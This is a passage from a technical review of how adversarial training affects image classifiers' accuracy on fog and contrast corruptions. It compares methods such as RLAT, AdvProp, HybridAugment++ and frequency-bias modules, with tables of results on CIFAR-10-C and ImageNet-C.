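Fog and contrast accuracy fall with each increase in the budget, even while the average is rising. Even the smallest budget, a change of length 0.01, lowers contrast accuracy by 4 points, though spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image it is less than a twentieth of one brightness level per value. A drop of that size between two networks could be an accident of training, but a steady decline across eight budgets is much less likely to be. The evidence for a contrast penalty also doesn't depend on any one standard model, since contrast accuracy keeps falling from one robust network to the next.

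The budget with the best average is 0.1. It lowers accuracy by 1.5 points on clean images, 11.0 on fog and 12.9 on contrast, so the losses on fog and contrast exceed the clean loss by 9.5 and 11.4 points. Error rates also rise more on fog and contrast, by factors of 2.0 and 1.5, compared with 1.3 on clean images. The network is therefore not just a weaker classifier overall, which the first experiments had not ruled out.

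For the other budgets, accuracy on the brightness corruption can stand in for clean accuracy, because the two fell by almost the same amount at a budget of 0.1. By this measure, cutting the budget from 1 to 0.1 reduces the excess loss on fog by half, from about 20 points to about 10, and the excess loss on contrast by a third, from 18 to 12.

This fits poorly with the idea that the network has merely learned to ignore faint signals, because even at the strongest contrast setting, a budget of 0.1 is equivalent to only about 3/255 per pixel on the original image. Adversarial training evidently hurts accuracy on these two corruptions even at budgets far too small to hide an object.

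Kireev and colleagues note the fog and contrast losses, but their main summary is that adversarial training helps every family of corruptions. Grouping their scores in the benchmark's usual way shows a slight decline for weather, from 86.3% to 85.8%, because the fog loss outweighs the gains on snow and frost.

The loss of robustness is predictable because, as Kireev and colleagues note, resistance to attack does not extend much beyond the perturbation size used in training. Their networks withstand small $L_2$ attacks far better than a standard network does, but the tests stop at a length of 0.5 and don't include the customary $L_\infty$ attack of 8/255. A network trained at 1/255 is unlikely to withstand that attack, which can change every pixel by eight times as much.

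On larger photographs, the benefit of a small budget nearly disappears. With 100 ImageNet categories, average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 47.7% under the best $L_\infty$ budget and to 48.4% under the best $L_2$ budget. The network trained with the $L_2$ budget was slightly worse than the standard one at severity 1, but 2.5 points better at severity 5. Network size doesn't seem to be the reason for the small gain, because on CIFAR-10-C a Wide ResNet-28-10 gained a little more than the ResNet-18.

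### A budget measured by perception

Pixel distance is a poor guide to how different two pictures look. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change its values a great deal without anyone noticing. Kireev and colleagues therefore also tried a perceptual distance, LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network:

$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')^2=\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2 .$$

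Here $\phi_l$ is the output of layer $l$ and $\alpha_l$ is its weight in the sum. Finding the worst image within a given LPIPS distance is slow because the limit depends on a network. The paper's faster method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), doesn't search for an image. It adds a worst-case change directly to the activations at several layers, with a separate limit for each, even if no real image could produce those activations. One gradient step is enough, so training on CIFAR-10 takes 1.8 hours, compared with 1.3 for ordinary adversarial training with a small perturbation limit and 0.8 for standard training.

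RLAT, which uses a perceptual distance, raises the CIFAR-10-C average to 84.1%, slightly above the 83.4% of the best $L_2$ network. Accuracy on fog and contrast falls slightly, to 76.7% and 62.6%, so the perceptual distance does not help with these two corruptions.

Combining RLAT with AugMix gives better average accuracy. AugMix applies several random chains of operations to an image and blends the results with the original. An optional loss term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, penalizes the network for giving different predictions on the altered copies. The table gives accuracy in percent.

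| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Average, CIFAR-10-C | Average, 100-category ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 95.0 | 86.6 | 52.3 |
| AugMix and RLAT | 94.8 | 88.5 | 54.8 |
| AugMix with the extra term | 95.0 | 88.6 | 59.3 |
| AugMix with the extra term, and RLAT | 94.8 | 89.6 | 61.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the combination barely lowers clean accuracy. But RLAT alone raised average accuracy by 9.5 points while lowering fog accuracy by 11.8, so a further average gain of one or two points over AugMix could easily hide another loss on fog. AugMix also includes operations that stretch or equalize contrast, so any protection on low contrast might come from AugMix alone.

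### Separate normalization for attacked images

Some researchers use adversarial examples mainly to improve ordinary accuracy. The best-known method is AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) presented in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. It changes batch normalization, a step in most convolutional networks that rescales each channel of activations $z$:

$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta .$$

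The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the current batch of images during training and from stored averages afterwards, while the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Attacked images produce different statistics from clean ones, so a single set of averages fits neither well. AdvProp keeps a main set of these values for clean images and an auxiliary set for attacked ones, and shares all the other weights. Each training step computes the attack with the auxiliary set, passes the attacked images through that set and the clean images through the main one, and adds the two losses. At test time the network uses only the main set.

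Xie and colleagues report gains of 0.7 points on ImageNet and 6.5 on ImageNet-C for EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, and say that the method works better on bigger models. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) re-implements the method with a ResNet-50 and a five-step attack, and reports gains of 0.8 and 6.5 points. Ordinary adversarial training usually worsens both scores. The ImageNet-C gains are averages over the corruptions, so they don't show the effect on fog and contrast specifically.

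The useful results for fog and contrast are those Kireev and colleagues obtained with AdvProp on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent for their ResNet-18 networks, each tuned for the best average on corrupted images.

| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 74.6 |
| $L_2$ adversarial | 93.6 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 83.4 | 83.4 |
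| AdvProp | 94.7 | 88.2 | 68.6 | 77.0 | 82.9 |
| Noise on every image | 92.5 | 71.5 | 58.4 | 87.8 | 80.5 |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2 | 78.7 | 66.3 | 90.8 | 85.0 |

AdvProp loses 0.3 points on fog and 0.4 on clean images, so it has no excess loss on fog. On contrast it loses 7.8 points, which is better than the $L_2$ network but still 7.4 more than on clean images. These smaller losses come with a smaller gain on noise. The difference between fog and contrast is interesting because most explanations treat them as a pair.

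Clean images also help in noise training. When Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise of one fixed strength to every training image, the network was most accurate on images with nearly that much noise and less accurate on images with less. Leaving half of each batch clean largely fixed this on CIFAR-10 and recovered 7 to 8 points of accuracy on fog and contrast, although the tuned noise strength also changed. In plain adversarial training, mixing in clean images without separate normalization did not help on average.

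It is uncertain how much robust accuracy AdvProp loses, because neither the original abstract nor the CIFAR-10 comparison reports accuracy under attack. The main statistics handle only clean images in training, so there is little reason to expect strong robustness when the network uses them at test time. Switching to the auxiliary statistics would probably recover some robustness. Testing the same weights on fog with each set of statistics would help explain the fog penalty. If fog accuracy collapsed with the auxiliary set, the penalty would come largely from how the network normalizes its activations rather than from the filters that both routes share.

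### Coarser and more natural attacks

Most vision transformers have no batch normalization, so AdvProp can't be applied to them unchanged. Pyramid adversarial training, a method by Herrmann and colleagues for ViTs, changes the attack. It adds several layers of perturbation to the image. One layer varies from pixel to pixel, and the others are constant over larger blocks and can make bigger changes. The network therefore trains on broad patches of altered brightness as well as fine noise.

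*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) replaces the separate attack on each image with one pattern shared by all images. This gives a similar gain in accuracy and cuts training time by up to 70%. The shared patterns also have more varied values at the coarse levels than attacks on individual images, which rely more on single pixels.

Training against a coarse attack may not prepare a network for fog, even though fog's cloud is also a broad pattern of light and dark. Yin and colleagues' network became much less accurate on fog after training on random noise with fog's spectrum. Pyramid training aims to improve clean and out-of-distribution accuracy, but we can't infer from gains on those how accuracy on fog changes.

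The discrete method in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* goes further from pixel noise. Before choosing codes, its image-compression network describes each part of the photograph by a vector $v_{ij}$. It then picks the closest entry $z_k$ in the codebook:

$$v_{\mathsf q}=\arg\min_{z_k}\|v_{ij}-z_k\| .$$

A change to the photograph affects the codes only if it pushes some vector closer to a different entry. Rounding therefore removes much of the faint noise in an ordinary attack, which may be why the heavily augmented ViT gained accuracy on both fog and contrast.

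### Two expert networks

*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) trains one network for high-frequency corruptions and another for low-frequency corruptions, then averages the probabilities that the two assign to each category.

The high-frequency expert trains with a penalty on total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values in a feature map $F$:

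$$TV(F)=\sum_{p\sim q}|F_p-F_q| ,$$

where $p\sim q$ runs over all pairs of positions that are next to each other, horizontally or vertically.

The penalty on the first layer smooths out the erratic responses that noise would otherwise cause. Fine-tuning on Gaussian noise and blur strengthens the effect. The low-frequency expert is instead fine-tuned on images with altered contrast. Both experts start from strong augmentation with AugMix and DeepAugment. DeepAugment distorts photographs by passing them through image-processing networks with randomly disturbed weights.

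The total-variation penalty leads to the same trade-off as adversarial training, but without adversarial examples. In a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet categories, it lowered the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%, but raised the error on clean images and on the fog, contrast and brightness corruptions.

Contrast training left clean error at 11.8% and reduced errors on contrast, fog, frost, brightness and some kinds of noise. Saikia and colleagues compared this success with Yin and colleagues' failure with low-frequency noise. A low-frequency change can apparently be useful in training if it only fades or strengthens the picture and otherwise leaves it intact.

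The full-ImageNet results include an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from earlier work. The table gives clean error in percent and corruption errors as a percentage of AlexNet's.

| ResNet-50 | Clean error | Fog | Contrast | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 66 | 71 | 76.7 |
| Adversarially trained | 46.2 | 118 | 111 | 94.0 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2 | 54 | 48 | 53.6 |
| Average of two such networks | 24.0 | 53 | 46 | 51.9 |
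| High- and low-frequency experts | 22.7 | 53 | 35 | 47.9 |

The adversarially trained network does worst on fog and contrast, as on CIFAR-10-C. If AlexNet misclassifies about 79% of the images in both cases, as its average suggests, adversarial training lowers accuracy by roughly 41 points on fog and 32 on contrast. Clean accuracy falls by 22 points, so the excess drop is about 19 points on fog and 9 on contrast. However, this network is a poor classifier, and comparing error ratios doesn't help. Its clean errors nearly doubled, and the standard network already misclassifies about half of the foggy images, so fog errors could hardly have more than doubled.

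The experts are much more accurate on contrast than an ordinary pair of augmented networks, but no more accurate on fog. The contrast gain isn't surprising, since one of the experts was trained on changes of contrast. Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023) object in *HybridAugment++* that the method trains on ImageNet-C's own corruptions.

The approach looks somewhat better in tests on real weather. On objects cut out of traffic photographs taken in fog, the error was 26.3% for a standard ResNet-50, 19.0% for an average of two augmented networks, and 17.7% for the experts. However, the experts were no better than a single augmented network at finding objects in whole foggy scenes.

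Neither expert is adversarially trained, and Saikia and colleagues don't measure robust accuracy. Simply averaging the contrast expert's predictions with those of an adversarially trained network would probably lose the robustness, because an attack can make the contrast expert give a wrong answer a higher probability than the robust network gives the right one. Suppose an attacked image of a fire engine leads the contrast expert to give "tractor" 99%, while the robust network gives "fire engine" 60% and "tractor" 10%. The averages are about 55% for "tractor" and at most 31% for "fire engine", so the combined prediction is wrong.

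### Mixing frequencies between images

HybridAugment, the simpler of two methods from Yucel and colleagues, combines the coarse part of one image with the fine part of another:

$$x'=LF(x_i)+HF(x_j).$$

A Gaussian blur produces the coarse part $LF$, and the fine part $HF$ is whatever the blur removes. The new picture keeps the label of $x_i$, so the network learns that fine detail can be misleading. HybridAugment++ also describes the coarse part as a sum of waves and replaces their amplitudes (how strong each wave is) with those of a third image, but keeps their phases (where the peaks fall). Both methods also have a version that mixes differently altered copies of a single image.

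Training a network to rely less on fine detail improved its performance in fog, though it should have hurt performance if dependence on low frequencies is the problem. The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks, on the same scales as the last table.

| Training | Clean error | Fog | Contrast | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 75 | 79 | 80.6 |
| HybridAugment | 23.2 | 65 | 69 | 71.2 |
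| HybridAugment++, mixing different images only | 23.5 | 59 | 64 | 69.7 |
| HybridAugment++ | 23.7 | 58 | 63 | 67.3 |
| HybridAugment++, stronger blur | 25.5 | 63 | 68 | 65.8 |
| Amplitude swap over all frequencies | 24.4 | 55 | 58 | 69.3 |

The standard network in this comparison is unusually weak. Compared with the original benchmark's ResNet-50, which scored 66 on fog and 71 on contrast, HybridAugment++ still gains 8 points on each, about half its gain over the weaker network.

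The most likely reason is that lowering contrast changes an image's amplitudes but not its phases, so a network that has learned to rely on phase should cope well with faded images. The results fit this explanation, since an earlier method that swaps amplitudes over the whole spectrum does best on contrast. Ordinary contrast augmentation cannot be the cause, because the version that only mixes different images does nearly as well as the full method without using the random contrast operations.

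Strengthening the blur improves the average but raises errors on fog and contrast by about 8%. Errors on clean images rise by about the same percentage, so there is no sign of a weakness specific to fog and contrast.

Yucel and colleagues also trained a Swin-Tiny transformer with the method. Its mCE improved from 59.5 to 54.8, and clean accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.6%.

HybridAugment++ was also combined with a one-step form of adversarial training in separate CIFAR-10 networks. These reached 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.2% for adversarial training alone, while clean accuracy was half a point lower. So the augmentation doesn't reduce robustness, but we don't have fog or contrast scores for those networks. The good fog scores come from ImageNet networks trained without adversarial examples.

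### Changing the frequency balance inside a robust network

Two further methods keep the usual adversary and change how the network uses frequencies. They push in opposite directions.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, try to bring fine detail back. They found that an adversarially trained network hardly improves once it has the coarse part of an image, as if the rest didn't matter. Their module sits after the first convolutional layer. A filter borrowed from the detection of hidden messages in pictures picks out fine variation in the features $X$, and from it the module computes an attention map $A$ with values between 0 and 1. A small network $\varphi$ then reworks the part of the features that the map selects:

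$$\tilde f=\varphi(X\odot A)\odot A+X\odot(1-A).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. An extra loss term keeps the ratio of high- to low-frequency attention close to a target, so the network can't discard fine detail. The module adds less than 2% to the training time of a Wide ResNet-34-10.

Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, instead give coarse variation more weight. They split the features into a smoothed version $\hat x$ and the remainder, and recombine them:

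$$\alpha\,\hat x+(1-\alpha)(x-\hat x),\qquad 0.5\le\alpha\le1 .$$

The network learns $\alpha$ for each channel. The limits ensure that fine detail never counts for more than coarse variation.

Both changes raise robust accuracy. The table gives results in percent for Wide ResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adversarial weight perturbation, shown in the last rows, also disturbs the network's weights during training.

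| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training in Zhang and colleagues | 85.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with fine detail restored | 85.9 | 53.8 |
| Adversarial training in Bu and colleagues | 85.3 | 51.4 |
| The same, with more weight on coarse variation | 86.0 | 51.9 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 85.6 | 53.9 |
| The same, with fine detail restored | 85.2 | 54.6 |
| The same, with more weight on coarse variation | 85.2 | 55.2 |

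If opposite changes both help, the frequency balance probably isn't what decides robust accuracy. Bu and colleagues have more direct evidence, although they interpret it differently. They fixed $\alpha$ in a ResNet-18 at values from 0.1 to 1, which takes the network from mostly fine to purely coarse features at the points where they applied it. Accuracy under a 20-step attack stayed between 53.2% and 54.2%. It seems that the frequencies a robust network uses can change a lot without the network losing its robustness.

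Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a ResNet-18 on only the features that their map selected as high-frequency. It scored 46.3% under AutoAttack, less than a percentage point below the network with all its features, though clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 76.5%. The selected features are not purely high-frequency, since the map reweights the original features and some coarse variation must get through.

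Restoring fine detail is a promising but unproven way to reduce the penalty on fog. It should help if dependence on coarse variation causes the penalty, and Chan and colleagues' one-step network did gain about 4 points on fog when they pushed it towards high frequencies. But that network had almost no real robustness. Zhang and colleagues tested clean images and several kinds of attack, but no corruptions. Bu and colleagues did the same, except that they also tested some random noise.

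In 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed diffusion-guided training, which also makes a robust classifier less sensitive to low frequencies. Its effect on fog is just as uncertain.

### Robust accuracy and fog accuracy together

The next table compares the methods. The last three columns give each network's errors as a multiple of a standard network's, so a value below 1 means fewer errors. For the two ResNet-50 rows, the standard network is the one from the original benchmark. The first row is the ordinary adversarial training that Chan and colleagues tested.

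| Method and network | Training budget | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Clean | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training, ResNet-18 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 49.6% | 3.00 | 3.16 | 2.36 |
| Small budget, ResNet-18 | $L_2$, 0.1 | not given | 1.31 | 1.96 | 1.55 |
| RLAT, ResNet-18 | limits on activations | not given | 1.41 | 2.03 | 1.58 |
| AdvProp, ResNet-18 | $L_\infty$, tuned up to 8/255 | not given | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
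| Discrete adversarial training, ViT | changes to image codes | tested only up to 1/255 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Two experts, ResNet-50 | no adversary | not given | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| HybridAugment++, ResNet-50 | no adversary | not given | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Fine detail restored, Wide ResNet-34-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 53.8% | – | not given | not given |
| More weight on coarse variation, Wide ResNet-34-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 51.9% | – | not given | not given |

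Ordinary adversarial training is the only method with results for both robustness at 8/255 and fog, and it does badly on fog. The small budget and RLAT improve on ordinary adversarial training clearly because they use a weaker adversary, and fog errors still double. AdvProp and the discrete method do better on fog because they don't require the network to resist pixel noise on the images it is given at test time. I suspect most of their advantage would disappear at full robustness, though nobody has shown this.

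The two frequency modules are a different case, because their robustness is real and their accuracy on fog and contrast, which is still missing, would be easy to measure. Both sets of networks are Wide ResNet-34-10s trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with similar clean and robust accuracy but opposite frequency preferences. Running them on the fog and contrast images of CIFAR-10-C would be a very direct test of the frequency explanation. If the explanation is right, the networks with restored detail should do clearly better in fog.

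Contrast augmentation may be the more practical remedy, since it improved accuracy on both fog and contrast in standard networks without hurting clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues have in effect already tried it on robust transformers, because their training recipe uses RandAugment, which includes contrast changes, and still produces a strongly robust Swin-B. If training on low-contrast images protects a robust network, the Swin-B's separate contrast score should show it.
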